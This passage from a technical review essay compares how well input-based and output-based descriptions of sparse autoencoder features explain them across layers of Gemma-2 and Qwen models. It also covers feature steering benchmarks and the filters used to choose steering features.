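Among features that pass the other two tests, 43 have an Output score between 0.5 and 0.6, and only two score between 0.4 and 0.5. Without the pass mark, these counts would probably be much closer.

Even so, the improvement in early layers is too large to dismiss. The share of features that passed all three tests rose from 10% to 84% at layer 0 and from 14% to 90% at layer 24. So for at least 84% of the layer 0 features, the agent found a description that covered half or more of the promoted logit change, after the penalty for suppressed tokens. Steering each feature in new texts after its description is final would be a good check on this. The output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues would work, since it uses prompts that the agent had no part in choosing.

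The searching also takes far more computation. DAFI used about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature, compared with about 4,800 for TokenChange. Liu and colleagues gave the same task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the same DeepSeek model. On 25 features, it averaged an Output score of 0.350 when it couldn't start new rounds after using up DAFI's usual budget, and 0.548 when it had no limit. The unlimited runs used 13.3 million tokens per feature. More searching therefore helped a general-purpose agent too, though much less efficiently.

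Some of DAFI's efficiency comes from practice, because the agent keeps notes on revisions that worked and consults them for later features. Liu and colleagues set aside 50 features and tested the agent on them repeatedly as it worked through 120 others. The share that passed all three tests rose from 58% to 92%, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.0 to 2.4. Most of the gain in the pass rate came within the first 20 features. A single attempt by an explainer without such notes may therefore be a poor guide to how well features at a given layer can be explained.

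### Input scores for the same features

The DAFI study scored its input descriptions as well, so it's possible to compare the two sides of the same 250 features. The first column below is the share of sentences intended to activate the feature that did so, and the second is the share of near misses that didn't. Each cell gives the first attempt and then the revised description:

| Layer | Intended sentences that activated the feature | Near misses that did not |
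|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% → 96% | 94% → 96% |
| 6 | 84% → 95% | 79% → 92% |
| 12 | 84% → 95% | 80% → 90% |
| 18 | 86% → 90% | 75% → 91% |
| 24 | 86% → 94% | 74% → 94% |

On the first attempt, input descriptions are most accurate at layer 0 and less accurate in later layers, the opposite of the trend for outputs. Most of the decline comes from near misses, where the score falls by 20 points between layers 0 and 24. The share of intended sentences that activate the feature falls by only six points, nearly all of it before layer 6. A first description of a later-layer feature usually names something that activates it but is too broad. The more lenient input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues would seldom detect this problem.

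Revision removes most of this trend too. At layer 24, the share of near misses that correctly fail to activate the feature rises from 74% to 94%, close to layer 0's 96%. So in Gemma-2 2B, input descriptions work better in early layers and output descriptions in late ones on the first attempt, but an agent that tests its own work can largely close both gaps. The same reservations apply, since the agent also revises its input descriptions until they pass.

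Layer 24 still scores higher on how well the evidence supports the sentence connecting a feature's input and output descriptions. A judge rates this from 1 to 5, and after revision the average was 4.28 at layer 24 and between 3.86 and 3.94 at the other layers. Connecting a feature's inputs to its outputs seems easier near the end of the model, even when the output descriptions score about the same across layers. Liu and colleagues add that this doesn't make every deep feature a better choice for steering.

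### A less regular pattern in Qwen

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, using 20 features from each of five layers. They ran the agent once without its notes from Gemma and once with them. All of these scores are for final descriptions, after any revision:

| Layer | Output score without notes | Output score with notes | Intended sentences that activated the feature (with notes) | Near misses that did not (with notes) |
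|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.446 | 0.475 | 88% | 89% |
| 7 | 0.176 | 0.327 | 57% | 89% |
| 14 | 0.518 | 0.535 | 70% | 72% |
| 21 | 0.371 | 0.506 | 69% | 90% |
| 27 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 95% | 89% |

Layer 27, the last layer, has the highest output score in both runs, as one would expect if output-centric explanations work best close to the output. But the scores don't rise steadily from layer to layer. Without notes, layer 0 scores higher than layers 7 and 21, and layer 7 scores far below the rest. Layer 7 also has the lowest score with notes.

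Layer 7 also has the lowest share of intended sentences that activate the feature. Distance from the output can't explain this, so its features may be harder to describe by either their inputs or their outputs, or the dictionary at that layer may have a problem. The last layer has the best-described triggers and effects, which goes against the idea that late features have complicated inputs. With only 20 features per layer, though, only the larger differences are likely to be real.

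As in Gemma, extra help made the most difference at the layers with the lowest output scores, with the notes helping most at layers 7 and 21. But a gap of 0.28 remained between the best and worst layers, compared with 0.055 in Gemma after revision. The agent averaged about 1.5 rounds of revision per feature in Qwen, roughly half as many as in Gemma. More rounds might have narrowed the gap, or some Qwen layers may have features that are hard to describe however long the agent searches.

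## Do features turn from tracking inputs to driving outputs?

Arad and colleagues argue that features do shift from tracking inputs to driving outputs. In Gemma-2 2B and 9B, they found that features in the first half of the model mostly match the tokens they activate on, while features in the last third mostly match the tokens they make the model produce. Their method doesn't use written descriptions of features, so a model that writes poor descriptions can't distort the result. But it depends on the logit lens, which makes the finding about early layers less certain than the one about late layers.

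### Two scores from one list of tokens

For each feature $i$, Arad and colleagues keep a list $L_i$ of the 20 tokens with the highest VocabProj values. Both scores start from this list.

The Arad input score measures how well the list matches the feature's trigger. Neuronpedia supplies between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature. In each one, the researchers find the token where the feature is most active, and these tokens make up $T_i$. The score is the share of them that are on the list:

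$$\text{Arad input score} = \frac{|\{t \in T_i : t \in L_i\}|}{|T_i|}$$

If the most active token is on the list in 40 out of 50 sentences, the score is 0.8.

The Arad output score measures how well the list matches the feature's effect. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the researchers steer hard, adding ten times the highest activation that any feature has at that point. They then look up which of the 20 listed tokens the model now ranks highest as the next token. If that token $t^*$ has probability $p(t^*)$ and rank $r(t^*)$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, its rank-weighted probability is

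$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(t^*)}{|V|}\right)p(t^*)$$

and the score is the increase that steering causes:

$$\text{Arad output score} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The second term is usually close to zero on a neutral prompt, so one model run per feature is enough. It takes about six seconds on one GPU.

The weighting by rank hardly affects the score. Gemma-2 has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and a token with a probability of 1% can't rank below 100th, so its weight is at least 0.9996. The score is therefore almost equal to the probability of the most likely of the 20 tokens. A score of 0.8 means that after strong steering, the model gives one of the projected tokens about an 80% chance of coming next.

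### From the first layer to the last

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer, 2,600 in the 2B model and 4,200 in the 9B model. All come from residual-stream autoencoders with 16,000 features. The typical scores follow the same pattern in both models:

| Depth | Arad input score | Arad output score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50% | high | near zero |
| between 50% and 66% | low | low |
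| 66–100% | near zero | much higher |

About 60% of all features have an Arad output score below 0.01. We would expect the pattern if distance to the input and the output determines what the projection picks up. Arad and colleagues add that it agrees with earlier research, which found neurons that promote coherent sets of tokens after about the midpoint of the model's depth. That research also used the logit lens to identify such neurons, so it isn't fully independent support.

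Late features can still respond to simple inputs. A feature that is active on "curly" and "blonde" and promotes "hair" would have an Arad input score of zero, although its trigger is easy to describe. The score would be zero only because the feature promotes a different word from the one it is active on, which is useful in late layers because the model's task is to predict the next token rather than repeat the current one. In Gemma-2 2B, the DAFI agent could describe the triggers of layer 24 features almost as accurately as those of layer 0.

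Part of the rise in the Arad output score also comes from how the score works. After the last layer, no layers remain between a feature and the unembedding, so steering hard enough will raise the feature's projected tokens whatever its direction is. The score also doesn't require the 20 tokens to have anything in common. Paulo and colleagues used random directions as a control for their own score. Computing the Arad score for random directions at each layer would show how much of the rise is due to the features themselves.

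### "Primary" and "hair"

The "primary" and "hair" features described earlier illustrate the contrast. The "primary" feature, number 9508 in layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B, has an Arad input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. The high input score means it is usually most active on the word itself. The "hair" feature, number 8827 in layer 22, has an Arad output score of 0.808 and an input score of 0, so none of its top activating tokens is on the list. Presumably it is active on words that tend to come before "hair".

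Arad and colleagues steered the model with each feature on the prompt "She saw a". With strong steering, the "primary" feature made the model repeat "school", and the "hair" feature made it repeat "hair". With moderate steering, the "primary" feature made it write about "a teacher who was responsible for teaching her son", and the "hair" feature produced fluent text about hair.

Arad and colleagues count the sentence about the teacher as showing no steering effect. But without noticeable steering the sentence was about a woman in black clothes, and a teacher is closely related to primary school. One sentence could be a coincidence, but together with the repeated "school" it suggests that the feature moves the model toward education, and does so before the text becomes incoherent. Steering doesn't produce the word "primary", but its effect isn't hard to describe.

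### Features that score high on both

Few features have high scores on both measures. Most lie close to one axis or the other when Arad and colleagues plot the two scores against each other. They give five exceptions from Gemma-2 2B:

| Layer | Top projected token | Arad input score | Arad output score | Listed word in the steered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | have | 0.911 | 0.126 | been |
| 13 | entered | 0.778 | 0.387 | into |
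| 17 | long | 0.867 | 0.354 | term |
| 18 | contact | 0.867 | 0.215 | lenses |
| 20 | missions | 0.867 | 0.299 | statement |

In each case, the steered text contains a word that often appears alongside the top projected token, as in "long-term" and "mission statement". That word ranks lower in the projected list.

To check this on more features, Arad and colleagues measured the pointwise mutual information between each feature's top projected token and the words produced by steering. This measure is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts and positive when they do so more often. Features with an Arad input score of at least 0.1 had clearly higher values than the rest, whatever their Arad output score. The average was negative for features that scored high only on output. Those features usually make the model write the top token itself, and a word seldom follows itself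 in ordinary text. The comparison covers only 100 to 200 word pairs per model. Arad and colleagues conclude that features with two high scores may be less suitable for steering, since someone who wants text about contacts would get text about lenses instead.

These features seem to work like the "primary" feature. They are active on a word and promote what comes after it. The main difference may be that "been" and "lenses" happen to be among the 20 projected tokens, while "school" apparently isn't. If Arad and colleagues had kept nine tokens instead of 20, the layer 3 feature's list would have left out "been". Its Arad output score would probably have been near zero, even though its effect on the model would have been the same.

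### What a near-zero output score means

So an Arad output score near zero can mean either that the feature has no clear effect or that it has a clear effect on tokens the projection missed. The second explanation is a serious possibility in early layers, because the projection leaves out the later layers. The paper's "primary" feature is an example.

The paper's other examples of features with high input and low output scores don't settle the matter, because they show little about what these features do when steered more strongly. Steering with features for "engineers", "machines" and "exposure" produced ordinary sentences about shoes, a friend's career and children's breakfasts. But the researchers used a factor of 0.2 for each, the lowest they tried, compared with 1.6 to 6 for the features in the same table that worked. This is probably because they chose the factor that gave the most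 projected tokens in the most fluent text. If a feature promotes other words, steering harder reduces fluency without adding projected tokens.

This possibility remains even if many early-layer features have coherent projections, as Arad and colleagues argue in defense of using the logit lens there. For example, one layer 1 feature projects to "cleared", "clearing" and "clearance", and is active on "cleared" and "clearing" in text about debris. Another projects to several forms of "delta" and is active on the Greek letter in formulas.

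Such lists are coherent but may only repeat the trigger, which is one reason Liu and colleagues based the DAFI Output score on measured logit changes instead of projection. A feature can have a high Arad input score even if its list doesn't describe its effect, so a high input score isn't evidence that the Arad output score uses the right tokens.

A better check would keep the Arad output score but replace the projected list with the 20 tokens that rise most when a feature is steered on one set of prompts. Researchers could then test whether the same tokens rise on other prompts. If early features still scored near zero, their effects would have to be weak or inconsistent. The results so far are mixed. Descriptions based on measured effects also did badly in early layers in Paulo and colleagues' experiment and in the DAFI agent's first attempts, but the agent's revised descriptions did about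 as well at layer 0 as at layer 24.

Steering experiments that don't use projected tokens also give mixed results. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) picks features that are more active on negated sentences than on affirmative ones, then tests whether steering with them can add or remove a negation. Steering with ten such features worked in only a few layers of each model, but these included layer 4 in Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, the best single feature tested was also in layer 4. These results show that some early features can drive the output, but only a small fraction of the tested features had a strong effect.

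*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports the opposite result for controlling the reasoning strategies of Qwen3-8B. Features for particular strategies were rare in layers 0 to 11 and common from layer 23 on. Even the best three features per layer gave poor control in shallow layers, while those beyond layer 20 worked well. A reasoning strategy depends on much more context than a negation, which can depend on a single word, so early layers may not represent strategies yet. The layers whose features drive the output may therefore vary with the kind of output.

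### Why both scores are low in the middle

Arad and colleagues suggest that features in the middle layers have intermediate roles, neither purely tied to the input nor strongly promoting particular outputs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) give a more specific reason why the Arad output score could be low in these layers. They removed features after layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, halfway through the model, one at a time in many contexts where each was active, and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Few features had roughly the same effect in every context.

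They distinguish features tied to fixed information, such as which country a city is in, from features that support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one of their tasks, copying, the prompt contains a string of random words followed by "enlarged", then repeats the string, and the model has to write "enlarged" again. A feature that helps with copying promotes a different word in each prompt, so no list of 20 tokens can describe its effect. The effects of these features were mostly diffuse. Features for factual information had more regular effects, but these usually still varied along several directions.

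If many middle-layer features are like this, a better projection wouldn't raise their Arad output scores much. The score also uses only one prompt, "In my experience,", which contains nothing for a copying feature to copy. But Hoang and colleagues studied a single layer. Testing whether such variation is more common in the middle layers would require repeating the experiment at layers 3 and 22.

### Filtering features for steering

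The Arad output score could be useful for choosing features to steer with, whatever it shows about a feature's role. Arad and colleagues tested this by steering the model with a feature as it continued 50 neutral openings, such as "The news mentioned", by up to 20 tokens. They counted how many of the feature's projected tokens appeared in each text. To exclude texts that just repeated one word, they left out steering factors for which the average count was above three.

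Without filtering, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6 projected tokens per text. Dropping features with scores below 0.01 raised it by about 0.4, and keeping only those above 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Keeping random subsets of the same size did not significantly improve the average.

Some of this gain could have come from choosing later layers, where high scores are more common, so the researchers repeated the test with only layers 16 to 25 of the 2B model and 24 to 41 of the 9B model. The average before filtering was about 0.8, and the strictest filter again raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Choosing late layers accounts for part of the improvement, but the score also distinguishes between features within those layers.

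This test's weakness is that it counts the same projected tokens as the score it is meant to validate. A feature that makes its projected tokens likely after one neutral prompt will naturally produce more of them after 50 others. The test confirms that the effect carries over to new prompts and longer texts, but a feature that reliably makes the model write about schools would still fail if "school" weren't among its projected tokens.

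### AxBench

AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this problem because a language model judges the text. The steered model gets ordinary instructions, and the judge rates each response from 0 to 2 for including the intended concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that fails completely on one gets zero. In the original results, autoencoder features did worse than much simpler methods.

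Arad and colleagues ran the benchmark on 1,000 pairs of concepts and features from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B, about half and three-quarters of the way through. In the table, LoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights, and ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labeled examples:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (AxBench's figures) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
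| LoRA (AxBench's figures) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (AxBench's figures) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Autoencoder features (AxBench's figures) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Arad output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is right relative to AxBench's own figures. But their scores were already higher than AxBench's before they applied the filter, especially at layer 31. The filter alone raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. They think the rest of the improvement may be due to different instructions or an unstable judge. The comparison with other methods has the same problem. Filtered features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, but a different judge rated ReFT-r1 on different instructions,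 and ReFT-r1 might also have scored higher in the new setup.

The results also suggest that good steering features can be found in middle layers as well as late ones. With the strictest filter, layer 20 did better than layer 31. High Arad output scores are less common in the middle of the model, but features that have them seem to be at least as useful there as in late layers. The averages are somewhat noisy, though. At layer 20, raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the score from 0.373 to 0.338.

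Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested the filter independently on 90 autoencoders that they trained themselves, all at middle layers. They compared it with a measure of their own, which is the change in the model's confidence in its most likely next token when a feature is amplified. This measure doesn't use projected tokens at all. These are the average AxBench-style scores:

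| Features used | Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | Qwen-2.5-3B, layer 17 | Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by Arad output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Choosing features by the Arad output score raised steering scores by 71% to 80%, close to the gain Arad and colleagues saw at layer 20. Choosing them by change in confidence raised scores more in all three models. That suggests the projected list isn't necessary for finding features that steer well and may exclude some of them. But the gains for the confidence measure are probably too high, because Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of features for each autoencoder and kept the one that steered best, which favors subsets that did well by chance.

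### Do activations help to choose features?

Arad and colleagues also conclude that a feature's activations poorly predict whether it will steer well. Wang and colleagues' results partly support this. Across their 90 autoencoders, scores for input-centric descriptions correlated only weakly with steering scores (rank correlation of about 0.30).

But better labels can make activations much more useful. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features of Gemma-2 9B with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature gets the label "alcohol", for instance, if it is active mostly in posts with that tag and in most of those posts. They also required an Arad output score of at least 0.001. Steering with the features they chose came close to LoRA on AxBench for several topics, at both layer 17 and layer 32. When they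 steered with the layer 17 "alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

Leaving out the Arad output score reduced performance only modestly. Features that had a clear topic, judged by their activations alone, usually affected the output as their labels suggested. Since layer 17 is less than halfway through the model, such features aren't confined to late layers. The selection was narrow, though, with at most 50 feature-label pairs per site, and the method didn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well. Features with common, well-defined topics may be easier to steer with than typical ones.

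Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, likewise found that activations are a useful but imperfect guide. They ranked features by how differently they behave on wanted and unwanted text, then steered with many of them at once. In Gemma-2 2B, this raised the success rate at avoiding toxic text from about 63% to 71–74%, depending on the ranking method. Some sets that included lower-ranked features did better than the top-ranked set, but they tried 32 random sets, and a few could have done better by chance.

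### A filter that didn't help in the smaller model

The DAFI study is the main evidence against the filter. Liu and colleagues tested it on 500 concept–feature pairs from layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B, about four-fifths of the way through the model. They compared it with their own filter, in which a language model reads DAFI's descriptions and scores and judges whether the feature is likely to steer toward the concept. Both filters used the same generated texts and the same ratings.

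To compare the filters at every level of strictness, Liu and colleagues plotted the average steering score against the share of pairs kept and measured the area under the curve. A filter that chose at random would stay near the unfiltered average of 0.140. DAFI's filter had an area 23% above that baseline and 30.5% above the Arad output score's, so the Arad output score did about 6% worse than no filter. They explain that in this model, features with high output scores often produced text that wasn't fluent or didn't follow the instruction.

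The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Arad and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-2 2B |
| Layers | 20 and 31 | 20 |
| Judge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini |
| Instructions | matched to each concept's type | AxBench's standard source |
| Rule for choosing the steering factor | most projected tokens relative to fluency | highest rating from the judge |
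| Largest factor | 100 | 10 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 |

In the 2B model, ratings fell once the steering factor went above 2, and from 3 upward most texts were repetitive. When Liu and colleagues used the earlier study's rule to choose among the same texts, the average dropped from 0.140 to 0.105. They didn't repeat the experiment on the 9B model, and they describe their result as consistent with the original finding.

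The choice of model and judge can't explain the failure by itself, because Wang and colleagues also used Gemma-2 2B with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and the filter worked in their experiment. Apart from details of the setup, the two experiments differ in depth. Wang and colleagues steered at layer 12 and Liu and colleagues at layer 20. The 9B results fit this pattern, with a large gain at layer 20 and a much smaller one at layer 31. In the middle of a model, most features have low Arad output scores, so the filter can remove many that would fail. In later layers, more features pass, and the ones that still fail may do so for reasons the score doesn't measure, such as making the text incoherent. This explanation is only a guess from a handful of layers, and running one protocol at several depths of the same model would test it.

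A feature with a high output score can still be hard to steer with. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, selected features related to refusing harmful requests and discarded those that failed a check similar to the Arad output score. They then looked for the smallest steering coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. In Gemma-2 2B, 12% of the features at layer 20 and 27% at layer 22 never reached that threshold. In the 9B model, 3% failed to reach it at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36. In Llama 3.1 8B, every feature reached it at both layers tested, but the average coefficient was slightly higher in the deeper layer.

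A likely reason is that residual stream vectors tend to get longer as layers add to them, so the same steering coefficient makes a smaller relative difference late in the model. Khan and colleagues didn't adjust for this, and many of the features that missed the threshold might have reached it with stronger steering. Late features may therefore need stronger steering to change the model's behavior, even if their effects are easier to read from their projections.

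## When both explanations of a feature hold, do they say the same thing?

The two explanations usually differ. Two studies compared pairs of explanations, and the input and output explanations matched for 41% of features in one study and 29% in the other. Most of the other pairs were related, as when a feature responds to text about tourism and makes the names of destinations more likely. For a small share, the researchers found no connection. Neither study reports how these shares change with layer depth.

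### 100 pairs read by hand

Gur-Arieh and colleagues took a random sample of 100 Gemma-2 2B features, half from the residual stream and half from MLPs, and compared each feature's MaxAct description with its VocabProj description. They left out TokenChange because its descriptions were often similar to VocabProj's. They sorted the pairs into four groups:

| Relation | Share | Example | Activating texts | Projected tokens |
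|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | layer 3, MLP | genres of storytelling | storytelling genres, especially horror and suspense |
| Complementary | 23% | layer 19, MLP | political events and milestones | days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Output side more general | 23% | layer 21, residual stream | something more specific | birdwatching and ornithology |
| Unrelated | 13% | layer 19, MLP | notable places, organizations or events | self-reflection, purpose and generalization |

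Complementary descriptions cover different aspects of a feature and together explain it more fully than either does alone. The feature that is active on text about business competition and promotes "war" has descriptions of this kind. The layer 19 feature for political events may promote words like "week" because news reports usually mention when something happened.

The unrelated pair in the table may be more closely related than it looks. TokenChange's description of the same feature mentions the word "general". If the feature promotes that word, the explainer working from VocabProj's tokens may have turned it into "generalization". Names such as "General Motors" would then connect the output to the organizations on the input side. This is a guess, but a poor description can make a feature's input and output look unrelated when they are related.

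Gur-Arieh and colleagues considered only descriptions that passed both the input test and the output test. If every description had to pass both, the sample over-represents features whose inputs and outputs match, because a description written from activating texts would also have to fit the steered text. Some of the unrelated pairs could include a description that passed by luck, since a useless description passes the output test a third of the time. With 100 features, the larger shares are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

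### 215 pairs from the DAFI study

Of the 250 Gemma-2 2B features in the DAFI study, 215 ended up with input and output descriptions that both reached their pass marks. Liu and colleagues sorted these pairs into three groups, using a language model and then reviewing its labels themselves:

| Relation | Share | Example | Active on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: both sides express the same core concept | 29.3% | layer 24 | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
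| Shift: evidence links two different concepts | 63.7% | layer 12 | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Break: no established link | 7.0% | layer 0 | "progress" and related forms | British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an input description alone often misses what a feature promotes. How much this matters depends on the feature. One layer 6 feature is active on trucks and promotes "freight" and "loading", so someone who knew only the trigger could guess the effect fairly well. But a layer 12 feature for currencies promotes "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican", so steering with it to get more text about exchange rates could produce text about countries instead. A layer 0 feature active on "alone" promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", which would be hard to predict from the trigger.

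The line between Equivalent and Shift is blurry. Limestone and construction materials count as Equivalent, while Malibu and tourist destinations count as a Shift, although both pairs match an example with its category. A layer 24 feature that is active on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes" also counts as a Shift, though one could reasonably say that its inputs and outputs are both about legislation.

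People disagree about these labels too. Two of the study's authors independently labeled 40 features and chose the same relation for 70% of them (Cohen's kappa was 0.576, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed on 92.5% of the features about whether the proposed connection between input and output was plausible. Most of their disagreements were therefore probably about the kind of connection, so the 93% of pairs with some link is more reliable than the split between Equivalent and Shift.

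But 93% may also be too high because DAFI's agent tried to find connections before anyone counted them. As long as the judge rates the connection between a feature's two descriptions below 4 out of 5, the agent can rewrite the connecting sentence or steer the feature in other texts to look for a clearer connection. Revision raised the average rating from 3.0 to 4.0.

The rating also influences the labels, because the model that assigns the labels is given the rating. Of the 215 features, 200 passed the connection test and 15 failed. Breaks make up 7.0% of the features, which is also 15, so they are probably the same ones that failed. If so, the share of Breaks depends heavily on one judge. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the ratings, it agreed with the original judge on 80% of the pass-or-fail decisions, a lower rate than for output descriptions.

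Language models are good at finding connections, including loose ones. For example, the judge accepted that being alone evokes strongly negative feelings. A simple control would pair each input description with the output description of a randomly chosen feature and run the same classification. If the judge called many of those pairs Shifts, a good part of the 63.7% would be weak evidence about the features.

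### Why 41% and 29% aren't directly comparable

It would be natural to treat Similar and Equivalent as the same category and conclude that the studies disagree by 12 points. But the studies differ in almost every step:

| | Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features compared | 100 | 215 |
| Autoencoders | residual stream and MLP | residual stream only |
| Evidence for the output description | projected tokens | measured logit changes in activating texts |
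| Revision | none | up to ten rounds |
| Selection | passed the input and output tests | passed DAFI's stricter input check and its Output score |
| Labels | assigned by hand | assigned with a language model, then reviewed |

The categories don't match either. A layer 0 feature in the DAFI study is active on mentions of Mswati III, the king of Eswatini, and promotes "Prince", "Royal" and "King". Liu and colleagues call this a Shift, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues would probably put it in the group whose output side is more general. Shift seems to cover that group and the complementary pairs, which together make up 46%, plus some pairs that Gur-Arieh and colleagues would call similar.

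The evidence used for the output description may matter most. VocabProj tends to repeat the trigger in early layers, so the first study would probably count the "primary" feature in layer 8 as similar. Measured logit changes might show that the feature promotes "school", which would make it a Shift. Such cases would raise the first study's share of matching pairs even if both studies examined identical features.

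The mix of autoencoders may have the opposite effect, because half of the features in the first study come from MLPs, where the tokens a feature promotes seldom activate it. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require both kinds of output description for the same features.

### No breakdown by depth

The researchers in both studies picked their example features to illustrate the categories, so the examples can't show whether the two explanations agree more or less with depth. The two sets also suggest opposite trends. In the DAFI examples, the explanations are more alike at later layers, with the Break at layer 0, the first Shift at layer 12 and the Equivalent pair at layer 24. In the other study, the similar pair is at layer 3 and the unrelated pair is at layer 19.

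The published Shifts include at least one feature from each of the five layers Liu and colleagues tested. Features that link different concepts therefore exist throughout the model, but how common they are at each depth is unknown.

Liu and colleagues could get a rough answer from the labels they already have. With about 43 features per layer, the share of Shifts at each layer would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to detect a large change across layers. Breaks average three per layer, which is too few for this comparison.

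A layer-by-layer breakdown of the first study would be harder to interpret. Arad input scores fall with depth, so similar pairs would probably become less common in later layers when the output descriptions come from VocabProj. Some of that decline would only mean that the projection stops repeating the trigger. Telling whether the features themselves change would require measuring their effects.

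### Output tokens as triggers for "dead" features

If a feature's output evidence resembles its trigger, researchers should be able to use that evidence to find texts that activate the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried this on "dead" features, which had never fired on Neuronpedia's sample of text. Such features make up as much as 29% of some Gemma-2 dictionaries. Prompts based on VocabProj and TokenChange activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features and 9.1% of the dead MLP features, which supports the resemblance mainly for the residual stream.

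One of the revived features was the layer 23 feature that VocabProj described as being about gaming. It activated on a sentence about player agency and branching narratives. When the researchers steered with it, the model wrote about game balance and the football game *FIFA 22*, so the description fit both the feature's input and its output.

The 62% may be slightly too high. The paper reports 491 revived residual-stream features, which is 62% of about 790. But the researchers describe their sample of 1,850 features as evenly divided between the residual stream and MLPs, which would mean about 925 of each and a rate of 53%. The gap between the two types of feature is large either way.

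A likely reason for the gap is that the residual stream contains the current token's own vector. If a feature projects to a token, that token's vector will often point in the feature's direction as soon as the token enters the model. An MLP's output doesn't include the token's own vector, so it lacks this direct link between the feature's input and output tokens.

This also limits what the experiment shows about ordinary text. Only 12% of the revived features responded to one of the 150 sentences Gemini wrote for each, while most responded to a single listed token at the start of a text. A feature may respond to an isolated word without responding to normal uses of it. Any activation counted, however weak, and the listed tokens included ones that the feature suppresses. As a control, giving each feature 1,600 prompts made from another feature's tokens would show how many revivals came from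 the output evidence and how many from trying so many prompts.

### Output features with only an input description

MaxAct can also describe a feature's inputs correctly but leave out its effect on the output, even when that effect is more important. Parkhamchuk and Payne looked for such cases among the first 50 features of a residual-stream autoencoder at layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B. They took the explanations from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for describing features from activating texts, and checked whether each one covered most of the feature's activations, held up on edge cases, had clear boundaries, was concise, and mentioned any clear effect on the output.

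They judged 19 of the 50 explanations to be failures:

| Problem | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Output feature described only by its inputs | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

Feature 11, an output feature, is active where the next word is likely to relate to applications. An expert described it this way, and the description scored 55% on detection, close to guessing. Delphi's description of patterns in the input scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne call automated explanations of such features wrong, but a description that predicts activations this well is better called incomplete. Their claim also covers "all current automated methods", although they tested only Delphi and their own agent, and methods that use output evidence already existed.

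The focus on outputs only partly explains the low score for the expert's description. The scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, also seems to have had trouble applying careful descriptions of any kind. Across 27 features, experts' descriptions averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for Delphi's. For a feature that responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", the description that covered all three scored 59%, while the description "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%.

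Still, scoring only inputs discourages the search for output features. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could look up a feature's promoted tokens and steer the model, but it rarely did so because the results didn't improve its detection or fuzzing scores. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's.

Seven out of 50 is 14%, and a sample this small is consistent with a true share of about 6% to 27%. This doesn't conflict with the much larger share of Shifts in the DAFI study, because Parkhamchuk and Payne counted only features that are better explained by their effects, whereas a Shift can also have a good input description. All 50 features come from one layer about four-fifths of the way through the model, where output features should be fairly common if they become more frequent with depth. The same review at layer 5 might find fewer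 of them, but nobody has reported such a review.

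## Can interpretability scores from different layers be compared?

Scores from different layers can be compared, but they support only narrow conclusions. If layer 3 averages 80% on detection and layer 20 averages 70%, one explainer's descriptions predicted activations better at layer 3 for one sample of features and texts. The features at layer 20 may still be just as easy to describe by their outputs.

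### Two layers with equally good features

Suppose an early and a late layer each have 100 features, and every feature has either a simple trigger and a diffuse effect or a complicated trigger and a simple effect. Descriptions of triggers score 90% on detection when the trigger is simple and 60% when it is complicated. Descriptions of effects pass the output test 70% of the time when the effect is simple and 40% of the time when it is diffuse.

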